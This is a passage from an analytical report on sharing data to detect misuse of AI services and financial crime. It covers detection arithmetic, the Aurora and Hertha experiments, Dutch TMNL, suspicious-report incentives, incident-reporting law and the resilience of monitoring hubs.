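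A hub that received the four scores could add them up, and the ring's total would average 4. The spread of the total grows more slowly than its average, because chance high scores at some firms often offset chance low scores at others. For four independent scores the spread is √4, or 2. The ring's average is therefore 4 ÷ 2 = 2 standard deviations above that of innocent customers, twice as far as at any single firm. The threshold of 2.33 is only 0.33 standard deviations higher, so the hub catches the ring about 37% of the time. For *n* firms the detection rate is 1 − Φ(2.33 − √*n*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve lying below *x*.

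Firms can get part of this gain without handing over their scores. Engineers have studied the same problem in networks of sensors. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) considers two sensors that decide separately but are penalised jointly for mistakes. It shows that, with independent evidence, each sensor should still compare its own evidence with a threshold, but the designer has to choose the two thresholds together. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1988) considers many sensors that each send a short message to a centre. It shows that when the sensors are similar and their evidence is independent, giving them all the same rule is almost as accurate as choosing the best rule for each.

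For the ring, this means each firm sends the hub a yes or a no, and the hub raises an alarm when at least three of the four say yes. The firms can use a much lower threshold because nobody acts on a single flag. This catches about 27% of such rings, but each firm also sends the hub a flag for 14% of its innocent customers.

| Design | Threshold, in standard deviations | Rings caught at 1% false alarms |
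|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 2.33 | 9% |
| Four firms, separate alarms | 2.81 at each firm | 13% |
| Four firms send yes or no, and the hub needs three | 1.08 at each firm | 27% |
| Hub adds up all four scores | 2.33 on the combined score | 37% |

Pooling data could also reduce false alarms. Suppose a million people use all four services and a hundred of them run rings like this one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one firm would catch 9 rings and the hub would catch 37, and each would flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the hub raised its threshold until it caught only 9 rings, it would flag about 440 innocent people. For investigators with a fixed number of hours, that reduction may be more useful than catching more rings.

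### When the advantage shrinks

The calculation assumes independent errors, but real errors are often correlated. Someone who travels constantly and hides their location behind a virtual private network may look odd to all four firms at once. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the hub's detection rate falls from 37% to about 14%. Buying risk scores from the same supplier would also correlate the firms' errors. Correlation makes the yes-or-no system harder to design too. Tsitsiklis and Athans showed in 1985 that finding the best rules for correlated evidence is computationally intractable in general.

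The hub also has to link all four accounts to each other. If it links only three, it catches 28% of rings, and if it links two, 18%. A wrong link is worse than a missing one. If the hub links three of the ring's accounts to a stranger's account at the fourth firm, it catches about 20% and also puts an innocent person in the file.

Finally, a firm's staff may know things about a customer that don't fit into a score. If leaving these out halves the strength of the evidence that reaches the hub, the hub catches 9% of rings, the same share as one firm that uses everything it knows.

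The firm that sees unusual activity may also lack the context to explain it. NVB's *Wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen*, a briefing by the Dutch banking association, gives the example of a market trader with accounts at two banks. He pays in his cash at one bank, which has asked him where it comes from and accepted his answer. When the cash machine there is out of order, he uses the other bank, which has only seen his card takings and starts asking questions. A joint monitor would identify the deposit as normal for him based on the pattern of his payments, but only the first bank would know what he had told its staff.

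### Project Aurora

*Project Aurora* (2023), from the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, tested pooling on simulated payments. The data covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. The researchers planted two kinds of money laundering in the data. In complex layering, money fans out through many accounts and comes back together. In smurfing, launderers split a sum into amounts small enough to avoid reporting rules.

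The researchers compared what a monitor could find with the records of one institution, one country or all six countries. Monitoring by fixed rules within each institution, the usual practice, found at most 25% of the launderers. Machine-learning models using the same records found more than twice as many. With records from all six countries, the best model, a graph neural network, found about 80%. This type of model uses the connections between accounts as well as data on the accounts themselves.

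False alarms also fell. Most of the models trained on past cases produced about 40% fewer than fixed rules applied in a single institution when the models also used only one institution's data, and about 75% fewer when they used national data. Cross-border data reduced false alarms somewhat further.

Aurora's main result, that its methods found up to three times as many launderers, therefore combines the effects of two changes: replacing rules with better software and pooling data across institutions. Much of the improvement comes from the software, which any bank could buy now without sharing data. Pooling accounts for most of the later gains and for nearly all of the ability to see how the launderers' accounts connect.

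### Federated learning and Aurora's four arrangements

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without sending their records to each other. A central server sends each organisation a copy of the model. Each organisation trains its copy on its own records and returns only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server combines these changes into an updated model, and the process repeats.

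Aurora used this method in two of the four arrangements it compared. In the fully decentralised one, every institution kept its own payment records and took part in the training. In the hybrid, institutions sent their records to a pool in their own country, and the countries trained a model together. The other two arrangements used only central pools, one with a pool for each country and the other with a single pool for all six. The researchers protected the pooled records by encrypting identifying details and adding random noise to the payment data.

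| Arrangement | Who holds the payments | Launderers found | False alarms, compared with fixed rules in one institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised national | One pool per country | About 60% | Far fewer, close to the cross-border pool |
| Decentralised | Each institution | Slightly under 70% | 40% fewer |
| Hybrid | One pool per country, with shared training | About 70% | Over 75% fewer |
| Centralised cross-border | One pool for six countries | About 75% | 80% fewer |

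The single cross-border pool did best on both measures. But the national pools found fewer launderers than a network of institutions in several countries that shared no payment data. A monitor's reach can therefore matter as much for detection as whether it is centralised. The network's lead over the national pools is uncertain, because the BIS Innovation Hub also states that the network found twice as many launderers as fixed rules did. That would put its detection rate nearer 50%, below that of the national pools.

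The decentralised arrangement cut false alarms by 40%, no more than models achieved inside single institutions without any collaboration. It also tended to miss the links between launderers. Shared training had taught every institution what a launderer's account tends to look like, but each could still analyse only its own customers, so none could trace money that moved to another institution.

The same would happen with the fraud ring. Four AI firms could use federated learning to build a better detector of scam scripts or suspicious voice-cloning requests, but it wouldn't show them that accounts at different firms belonged to the same people. To learn that, they would have to compare phone numbers or payment cards. Aurora did not test such comparisons, so its results are evidence against a federated design that shares only models, but are little evidence about one in which nodes answer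 each other's questions.

### Project Hertha

Payment system operators already see transfers between all the banks that use their systems. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a 2025 experiment with the Bank of England, examined the narrower question of how much banks would gain if an operator told them what it noticed.

The researchers again used synthetic data, this time modelled on retail payments in the UK, with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and eight artificial banks. They planted 2,000 laundering schemes that followed ten patterns. Each bank could see everything about its own customers, across all payment methods. The payment system saw only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer, plus coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. To keep the comparison fair, every monitor flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest.

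| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Patterns the models had never seen | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All patterns | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The payment system alone did worse than the banks, despite seeing the whole network, because the banks' knowledge of their own customers was more useful than the wider view. When the banks combined their own knowledge with the network view, they found 12% more illicit accounts than before, or five more of every hundred illicit accounts. For patterns not seen before, the increase was 26%. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall improvement material but small, a more modest claim than Aurora's. Part of the difference is that Hertha compared collaboration with banks that already had good models, while Aurora's headline comparison was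 with fixed rules.

Banks did worse than on their own when they simply trusted the payment system's risk scores. Feeding those scores into the banks' models worked better than combining them with the banks' own scores by a fixed rule, because the models could give them more weight for the schemes where they had proved reliable. The gains came mostly from schemes that spread money over many accounts at many banks, and detection accuracy doubled for some of these. The payment system's scores added little where criminals used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash.

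About half the accounts that the best combination flagged would still have belonged to innocent customers, since the monitors flagged 1% of accounts and about 1% were illicit. An operator that wanted fewer false alarms could flag only the 500 riskiest accounts, of which 5% were innocent, but it would miss most of the crime.

### The need for confirmed cases

Hertha's clearest result was that models found more illicit accounts when trained on confirmed past cases. Using payment-system data, trained models found 39% of illicit accounts. Unsupervised models, which look for anything unusual without examples to learn from, found 6%, and between 92% and 95% of the accounts they flagged were innocent. Training helped even with crime patterns missing from the training data, where trained models found 31% and unsupervised models found 5%.

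Most unusual behaviour is innocent, so a hub that collected everyone's records and searched them for oddities would mostly flag innocent people. It needs a steady supply of solved cases to identify which oddities matter. Hertha's design therefore has banks investigate the accounts that the payment system flags and report their findings back to it, so that the operator can retrain the model. The researchers suggest that an operator could start with past fraud reports, police intelligence or artificial examples.

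AI companies can supply few of these cases because they seldom learn whether a banned user's targets lost money. A shared model trained only on the companies' own bans would learn to find the kinds of users they already catch. Victims' complaints and bank records could correct this, which gives AI companies a reason to connect to the banks' system even if they never pool prompts.

### What synthetic data cannot show

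The researchers planted the crimes in the artificial data, so they know how many the models missed. Nobody knows the total number of crimes in real payments, so a bank that claimed to have caught half of its launderers could not prove it. BIS Innovation Hub cites an estimate by Europol, the EU's police agency, that less than 2% of laundered money is recovered.

But the planted crimes were only those that experts had thought of. Aurora assumed that criminals' methods would stay the same over time, and that every institution recorded complete data in the same format. Hertha held back three patterns to test the models on something new, but the project had designed those patterns too. Real offenders would also study the monitor and change their behaviour, perhaps by keeping each scheme inside one bank or by moving to cash, where Hertha's network view helped least.

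*Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses records of over 200 million accounts and 300 million transactions from Alipay, the Chinese payment platform, and E-Commerce Bank. Laundering groups in these records had far more intricate structures than the patterns used in simulations, and a single group often mixed several structures. The paper's method could still find groups that moved money from one institution to the other, even when each institution's part looked normal. It compares the sets of cross-institution transfers connected to each account, so the two institutions do not have to combine their full records. However, it assumes that both use the same identifier for the same account.

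That study shows that cross-institution links exist in real data and that software can find them, but it is harder to tell how many the software missed. The same is true of a trial described in *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of the technical methods. In that trial, banks used encrypted transaction data from about 200,000 accounts to look for laundering networks that crossed between them.

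Aurora's researchers called for real-world pilots run alongside existing monitoring. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* page, last updated in July 2025, lists a second phase meant to deliver them. Such a pilot could at least count confirmed cases that the existing system had missed, which is the most useful figure available without knowing the total number of cases.

### Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

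The Netherlands had already tried pooling real customers' data. In July 2020, five banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for patterns that no single bank could see (Siegers, 2024, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*). Together the banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly.

In practice TMNL monitored the payments of business customers. The banks replaced account numbers and company names with codes that TMNL could not reverse. When its software found something unusual, TMNL sent an alert to the bank concerned, which could identify the customer and decide what to do. The banks could not see each other's transactions. TMNL was therefore a mixed design, with most of the analysis done centrally and investigation and reporting left to the banks.

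The published results are encouraging but measure speed more than detection. i-aml's *Information Technology Sharing Tools for Bank Institutions to Detect Financial Crimes* describes an early pilot in which TMNL and the Dutch authorities cut the time needed to map a complex laundering network from three weeks to two days. Hennie Verbeek-Kusters, the head of the Dutch financial intelligence unit, said that after a lot of trial and error the work produced "really very good reporting" from several banks. GCFFC's *Lessons in Private-Private Financial Information Sharing to Detect and Disrupt Crime*, a survey of such schemes, credits TMNL with helping to cut the time spent on financial intelligence tasks by 85%. Faster investigators can take on more cases, but these figures don't measure what share of laundering TMNL found or how many of its alerts were wrong.

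TMNL closed for legal reasons. Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* explains that the Dutch anti-money-laundering act did not allow banks to monitor transactions jointly. A bill would have changed this, but the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, sharply criticised it as disproportionate. The EU then agreed a new anti-money-laundering regulation. *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reports that in July 2024 the banks concluded that TMNL's model was incompatible with the regulation and wound the operation down.

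The critics and the banks disagreed over a trade-off, since collecting less data protects more people's privacy but makes monitoring less able to detect crime. An official memo published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, warned that limiting joint monitoring to high-risk customers would be less effective and perhaps unworkable for the banks. The bill would have excluded transfers of up to €100 between private individuals. NVB estimated that this would remove 60–70% of the payments otherwise eligible, and argued that a higher threshold would produce more needless alerts and hide parts of criminal networks. The banks had an interest in a wide scheme, but their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because money mules can move money in small amounts.

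TMNL closed after four years with the legality of its shared monitoring still unsettled. The closure does not show that pooling failed to catch criminals. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) predicts that the new EU rules will leave more room for some forms of data sharing, so a successor is possible. Anyone pooling AI companies' records would face the same legal question, with data that reveal much more about a person than a bank transfer does.

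### Tools inside payment networks

Payment networks have an easier time because the transactions already pass through them. Visa's *Transaction monitoring* page describes a system that scores transactions for risk from 0 to 99, using models that draw on billions of payments, and then tracks disputes and refunds. Mastercard advertises models trained on more than 150 billion transactions a year. Both companies sell these services, so their claims of success deserve some caution. But they have the confirmed cases that Hertha's models needed, because every disputed charge supplies one.

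Shared monitoring is also spreading to bank transfers. In India, the National Payments Corporation, which runs the country's instant-payment system, gives banks a monitoring tool that can raise alerts and decline payments. Since 2018, British banks have been able to follow stolen money from account to account with a tool from Vocalink, a Mastercard company that operates payment infrastructure. Outsiders can't easily tell how much these tools add, because a bank that blocks a payment after an alert might have blocked it anyway.

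Swift, which carries payment messages between banks around the world, announced the results of experiments with thirteen banks in 2025. A model trained by federated learning was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. This is a better result than Aurora's decentralised arrangement might suggest. However, Swift also used artificial transactions, and spotting known frauds is an easier test than spotting new ones.

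Vocalink's tool starts with a reported fraud and traces where the money went, whereas the models in Aurora and Hertha scan every account for suspicious activity. Hertha's researchers proposed testing this kind of tracing next. It avoids many false alarms, because an account that received money stolen from a known victim is suspicious from the start.

Collaborations between banks and police that start from a known case have also done well. GCFFC reports that when American police cases prompted firms to investigate together, the firms identified on average five times as many people linked to a possible laundering network as the police had known about. *Public-private partnerships for financial information sharing*, from the anti-corruption research centre U4, reports that between 2015 and 2025 the UK's JMLIT+, a partnership between banks and law enforcement, identified 10,700 accounts involved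 in suspicious activity that the police had not known about. U4 warns that such figures come from internal reviews and that independent assessments are lacking. Police also choose which cases to bring, and probably bring the ones where a network is likely.

Most of these schemes are still domestic, according to a 2026 study of 37 platforms for joint analysis summarised by IT Brief New Zealand. In the same study, 91% of anti-fraud leaders considered cross-border sharing essential. Maxwell, who led the study, introduced it on the website of its sponsor, which sells fraud-detection software (Maxwell, 2026, *FFIS Research*). The gap is nevertheless real, and it matters for AI misuse because the offender, the AI company and the victim are often in three different countries.

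### Would prompts link as payments do?

When a payment goes from one bank to another, both banks record the amount, the time and the two accounts, and anti-money-laundering rules require them to collect basic details of the sender and the recipient. Researchers can therefore link millions of transfers into a single network, as Aurora and Hertha did, where crime shows up as a pattern of payments.

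A prompt leaves a record at only one company, has no recipient, and contains nothing that links it to the ring's next prompt at another company. The fraud ring used a second chatbot to translate short texts that the first had written, so an analyst with both records might match the wording. But people often paste the same text into several chatbots for innocent reasons, and the ring could avoid a match by rewriting a sentence. Pooling prompts from the whole economy would collect people's medical worries and love letters but produce fairly weak links. The strength of those links is a guess, because nobody has published a test on the scale of Hertha.

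Account details are much closer to payment data. Visa already looks for hidden connections between email addresses, phone numbers, devices and IP addresses when it scores a transaction. AI companies hold the same kinds of details, including the phone number and card that exposed the fraud ring. Matching them doesn't require reading prompts, and firms may be able to do it without revealing their customer lists to one another.

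The links would be less reliable than bank account numbers, because banks must check who their customers are, while an AI company may accept a throwaway email address. A hub could mistake one careful offender for ten people, or ten colleagues sharing an office connection for a single heavy user. In the earlier calculation, a hub that links only three of the ring's four accounts loses about a quarter of its detections, and one that adds a stranger's account loses nearly half.

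The value of pooling also depends on how quickly companies share the data. Salv, which sells an intelligence-sharing platform to banks, cites a finding from Maxwell's study that criminals dropped by one bank try to open an account at another after a median of nine days. An offender banned by a chatbot company can sign up with a competitor the same day, without visiting a branch or showing a passport. If companies exchanged lists of banned accounts monthly, the lists would arrive too late to stop the second account, but they could still help an investigator connect it to the first.

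## Will firms send useful and candid reports?

A monitor that relies on firms' reports may receive so many weak ones that nobody finds the serious cases, or too few candid ones because firms hide whatever might hurt them. Banks have sent too many weak reports for decades. The problem with AI developers is mostly a lack of candid reports, though a badly designed law could quickly lead them to send too many weak ones as well.

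### What banks send, and how much of it anyone uses

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier (FinCEN, *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that serves as the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), received about 13,000 a day. The UK's FIU received 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025 (CILEx Regulation, *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025*, 2026), and banks sent 85% of them (National Crime Agency, *SARs Annual Report*, annexes).

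Nobody publishes a reliable figure for the share of reports that investigators use. Europol's 2017 study of European financial intelligence units found that only about 10% of reports led to further investigation, a share that had not changed since 2006. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed its members and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their reports.

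Newer official figures are narrower. FinCEN's numbers for five FBI programmes total about 20,000 reports that named a subject of the bureau's investigations, or 0.4% of all reports that year. This understates how much the reports are used, because 464 agencies can search them. Figures from the US tax service's criminal investigators are a better guide. About 89% of the cases they opened had at least one bank filing on the main subject, but only 12% of their investigations began with a filing. In the UK, reports helped in cases that denied criminals £230.4 million in the year ending 2023, 36% of the total value, according to the government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report*.

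The files therefore seem more useful for looking up existing suspects than for detecting new ones. Investigators who search for a suspect's name often find something. AI misuse reports would be harder to search this way, because developers often don't know their customers' real names.

Reports that ask for a specific decision are more useful. A British firm can ask the FIU for consent before making a payment it suspects, and such requests led to the denial of a record £382.6 million in 2024–25. FinCEN's programme for recovering stolen money handled only 392 referrals in fiscal 2025, each about a known payment, and its partners froze half of the $362.6 million involved.

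### The "crying wolf" model

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) explains why banks might send too many reports. In its model, a bank monitors a payment and receives a high or low signal about whether it is money laundering. The bank can report the payment or stay silent, but it can't pass on everything it knows. The government investigates and fines the bank for an unreported payment that it proves was laundering, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

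Let α be the share of payments that are laundering and δ the probability that the signal is right. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of laundering after each signal:

- after a high signal, β₁ = αδ ÷ [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)]
- after a low signal, β₀ = α(1 − δ) ÷ [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ]

In a simplified version of the bank's choice, filing a report costs *c*, the fine is *F*, and investigators have a chance *I* of uncovering laundering that nobody reported. The bank files when the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the cost of filing, or β × *I* × *F* > *c*.

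This example uses invented numbers to show how a bank's reporting changes as fines rise. Suppose 1% of payments are laundering, the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, a report costs $50, and investigators would uncover a tenth of unreported laundering. A payment with a high signal then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal has a 0.11% chance. If the fine is under $6,000, the bank reports nothing. Between $6,000 and about $446,000, it reports only payments with a high signal, so the government learns which payments are more likely to be laundering. Above that, it reports every payment, and the government learns nothing from the reports because a reported payment is no more likely to be laundering than one picked at random.

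Takáts suggests lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they bear some of the cost of excessive reporting. The model also implies that fines for failing to report should be lower for the worst crimes, because the government investigates these harder, which raises *I*. Legislators tend to set higher fines for these crimes.

The US evidence in the 2006 paper fits the model. Over the previous decade, fines rose and banks reported more, while prosecutions fell and estimates of laundering stayed level. The fines Takáts listed ranged from $24 million to $50 million each, whereas FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025. American law also protects banks from lawsuits by the customers they report, so an unnecessary report creates little more than paperwork for them.

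Italian evidence suggests that inspections are a better form of pressure than fines. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares banks' reporting before and after inspections with reporting at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts, in whose model banks also need some pressure to look for crime at all. But an inspector can see whether a bank's monitoring is sensible, while a fine for a missed case depends only on the outcome.

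### What the model implies for AI developers

Investigators rarely learn that a chatbot helped with a fraud unless its developer tells them, so *I* is close to zero and even a large fine may not persuade developers to report misuse. If a government responded by making the fine enormous, developers could switch directly from reporting no one to reporting everyone.

The range of useful fines also shrinks as signals get worse. If the bank's signal is right only 60% of the time, the bank sends informative reports only when the fine is between about $34,000 and $75,000, a range too narrow for legislators to target. Anthropic found that developers face similarly weak signals in technical biology, so fines for missed cases would work worst for some of the misuse that governments fear most. They would do less damage to reporting on voice-cloning scams, where a developer may see a list of targets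 and the sums to demand from each.

### The CyberTipline

Technology companies already send reports of child sexual abuse material to a central hub, the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit. US law requires online platforms to report such material that they know about, fines them for knowingly failing to do so, and protects them from most lawsuits over their reports. Banks face much the same incentives. The centre received about 20.5 million reports in 2024.

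About 67,000 of those reports involved generative AI. In 2025 the figure passed a million, but most of the increase came from Amazon. Bloomberg revealed in January 2026 that the company had scanned data it collected for training AI and reported what it found. Amazon had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little. It also could not say where the material came from, so the centre had nothing useful to pass on to police. The increase is therefore a very poor measure of how many offenders were using AI.

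*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, Stanford, 2024) found that police were overwhelmed and struggled to tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger. Many platforms left basic details out of their reports, including whether an employee had viewed the file. This matters because in parts of the US police need a warrant to open a file that no employee has viewed. One minute of an employee's time can save an officer days, but the platform has little reason to spend it because the delay falls on the police.

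### A billion users and ten thousand offenders

Even a company that wanted to send only good reports would have trouble, because offenders are rare. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 10,000 of whom misuse it, and its detector catches 99% of offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,900 offenders and about a million innocent people, so only about 1% of its flags would be right.

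Raising the detection rate would hardly help, because catching every offender would add only 100 correct flags, against a million wrong ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, though even then only 9% of the flags would be right.

The share of flags that are right depends on how common the offence is. If one user in a thousand tried some petty scam, half the flags would be right. If only ten of the billion users were trying to make a biological weapon, the same detector would probably flag all ten, along with a million other people. A single threshold for all misuse would therefore be a mistake.

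Further checks can make the detector useful by removing most of the innocent people it flags. The table assumes that each check keeps 90% of the offenders and only 2% of the innocent people who reach it.

| Stage | Offenders | Innocent people | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | |
| Automatic detector | 9,900 | about 1,000,000 | 1% |
| One further check | 8,910 | about 20,000 | 31% |
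| A second further check | 8,019 | about 400 | 95% |

At ten minutes per flag, the first check would take about 168,000 hours, or a year's work for around a hundred people. A company with a billion users can afford that. But the second check must use new evidence, because two analysts who read the same conversation will tend to make the same mistakes. A bank could supply this by confirming that the user's card had also received money from fraud victims.

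### Where to sort the flags

In the UK, most of the sorting happens at the hub. The National Crime Agency picks out the most sensitive reports for investigators and lets police search most of the rest. It doesn't routinely tell firms what became of their reports. American practice is similar, since FinCEN wrote about 540 analytical reports in a year when it received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. The ten largest filers sent about 45% of US reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, so better sorting at those firms could remove much of the burden.

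The case for having firms sort cases themselves is stronger for AI developers than for banks. The developer has the whole conversation and the account's history, while a hub would have only a short summary. The developer can also discard false alarms without sending a million people's private conversations to the government. But developers would need common rules for deciding which cases are serious, and Sidhu and colleagues note that AI still lacks these.

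But when firms sort cases themselves, they throw away the weak signals that pooling depends on. With the fraud ring from earlier sections, two of the three chatbot firms saw almost nothing suspicious, and a sensible analyst at either would have closed the case.

American banking has a partial solution. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, a police agency with credible evidence against a suspect can ask FinCEN to check whether financial institutions have dealt with that person. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine for each person. The institutions sent nothing about anyone else. AI developers could answer similar questions about a phone number or card, provided they had kept the flags they had dismissed for a few months. This would suit fraud cases, where a victim or bank usually supplies the first lead,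 but it wouldn't help find an offender whom nobody yet suspects.

Sorting at the firm also allows it to bury a case that exposes a failure of its own safeguards.

### Why firms hold back

The most useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would find the same details useful. Arnold and Llerena (2026) add in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A detailed account of an attack may also show rivals how a company's defences work, and competitors who meet to discuss an attack may worry about antitrust law.

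In the simplified model above, these risks add to the cost of filing. If a candid report carries a 1% risk of a $1 million lawsuit, its expected cost rises from $50 to $10,050. A firm might then stay silent, or meet its legal duty with a vague paragraph.

Regulators can also obtain records that a company did not volunteer. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents among other things. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has good reason to ask whether companies have misled their customers. But if a frank internal review can become evidence, lawyers may advise staff to write less down, and the company would then learn less from its reviews.

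Some evidence suggests that reporting duties don't yet overcome this reluctance. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Those were control incidents, which developers usually know more about than anyone else. Firms should find misuse somewhat easier to report, since most of the blame falls on the offender.

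### Legal protection in the United States

To encourage sharing, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats with each other and with the government, and protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. Congress has let the law lapse twice (*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, Bureaucracy Times, 2026), and a stopgap law of September 2026 extended it only to 11 December. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. A company's lawyers can't easily approve a permanent data feed when the protections for it may expire within weeks.

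In March 2025 the homeland security department also abolished an older forum, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), where officials and industry discussed threats. Its 2026 successor, ANCHOR-CI, restores the meetings but omits the liability protections that industry valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had relied on those protections to talk candidly. His members would benefit from such protections, but his claim is plausible because executives are unlikely to describe a breach in front of competitors and officials without them.

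The White House has since moved towards protecting some of the companies that report. On 12 November 2026, the Super Intelligence Force discussed how critical infrastructure providers could describe attacks without fear of legal consequences (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). Its members adopted no rule (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). A White House memo dated 7 December gave agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, including of incidents that companies have no duty to disclose. Agencies are to propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring, but firms remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report (Stan, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, 2026).

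The memo will probably have a limited effect. An agency can promise not to use a volunteered report in its own cases, but it would generally take a law to stop a victim from suing. The 2015 Act is limited to cyber threats, so it would protect a developer that shared the technical traces of a hacking group, but perhaps not one that warned a bank about a romance scammer.

The government has spoken more harshly to AI developers. In October the task force told them that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI laboratories (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). It is reasonable to treat the victim of an attack more gently than the company whose product helped the attacker. But the developer often has the first and best evidence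 of misuse, and for now it has less reassurance than the bank does.

### Aviation and India

American aviation has a well-known system for encouraging people to admit mistakes, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, set up the scheme in 1975 and handed the reports to NASA the following year, because aviators were more likely to confide in a body that couldn't punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

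India's planned AI incident database has a similar no-blame purpose, but the absence of a penalty gives companies less incentive to report than pilots have, because a company that stays silent avoids both a penalty and the embarrassment of reporting.

Aviation's methods only partly apply to AI. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies make the leading AI models, so a report describing how a model's safeguards failed would often reveal which company sent it. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. This would help officials learn about safeguards, but if it also removed account names and card numbers, the reports would be useless for catching fraudsters.

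*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes instead that AI companies jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards and review members' incidents. Members would have a financial reason to look closely at each other's failures, because they would all share the cost of a large claim. They might also have a common interest in keeping the public from hearing about those failures.

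### How each failure bears on the designs

Excessive reporting is most a problem for a hub that accepts unsorted flags or punishes firms for every missed case. Firms can then pass the sorting to the hub, as some platforms do with the CyberTipline. Sector-level and federated designs keep more of that work with the firms, but firms could still send too many reports if a regulator fined them heavily for missed cases. The penalties therefore matter at least as much as the architecture.

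Firms have reason to withhold information from a hub inside an enforcement agency, because that agency might prosecute them. The same problem affects voluntary federated sharing, where a developer can decline to answer a bank's question and competitors have reasons to hide their failures from one another. A central body that can require reports but cannot punish the firms that file them would get more candid reports than either, though it would need to be independent of the agencies that can punish them.

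A misuse report can also be split in two. The first part would give the account name, phone number, card and dates that other firms need to find an offender. These are facts about the customer, so reporting them requires little candour from the developer. The second part would explain why the safeguards failed, which is what lawyers worry about, and it could go separately and confidentially to a body like NASA. A government could make the first part compulsory for cases that the developer's own analysts have confirmed, and protect the second.

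## What happens when a monitoring centre fails or loses its funding?

A monitoring centre can stop reading reports because of a technical fault, a budget cut or the expiry of a law it relies on. Several separate centres should be harder to stop than one, as long as they don't all rely on the same supplier, funder or law. American cyber defence has provided an unplanned test of this since early 2025, because the national agency, a large information-sharing centre and the law that protects such sharing all lost support within months of one another.

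### The arithmetic of an outage

Suppose a monitoring hub is out of action 1% of the time, or 3.7 days a year. Ten nodes that each watch a tenth of the economy, and are each out of action 1% of the time, would give the same average coverage of 99%. But a hub failure leaves the whole economy unwatched, while the ten nodes would all have to fail at once to do that. If their failures are independent, the chance of this at any moment is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

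In exchange, the nodes have small gaps much more often. At least one of the ten is down 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> = 9.6% of the time, or 35 days a year. In a steady stream of similar frauds, 1% go unwatched under either design. The choice of design matters for rare and very serious cases, where a country would much rather have one sector unwatched than all of them.

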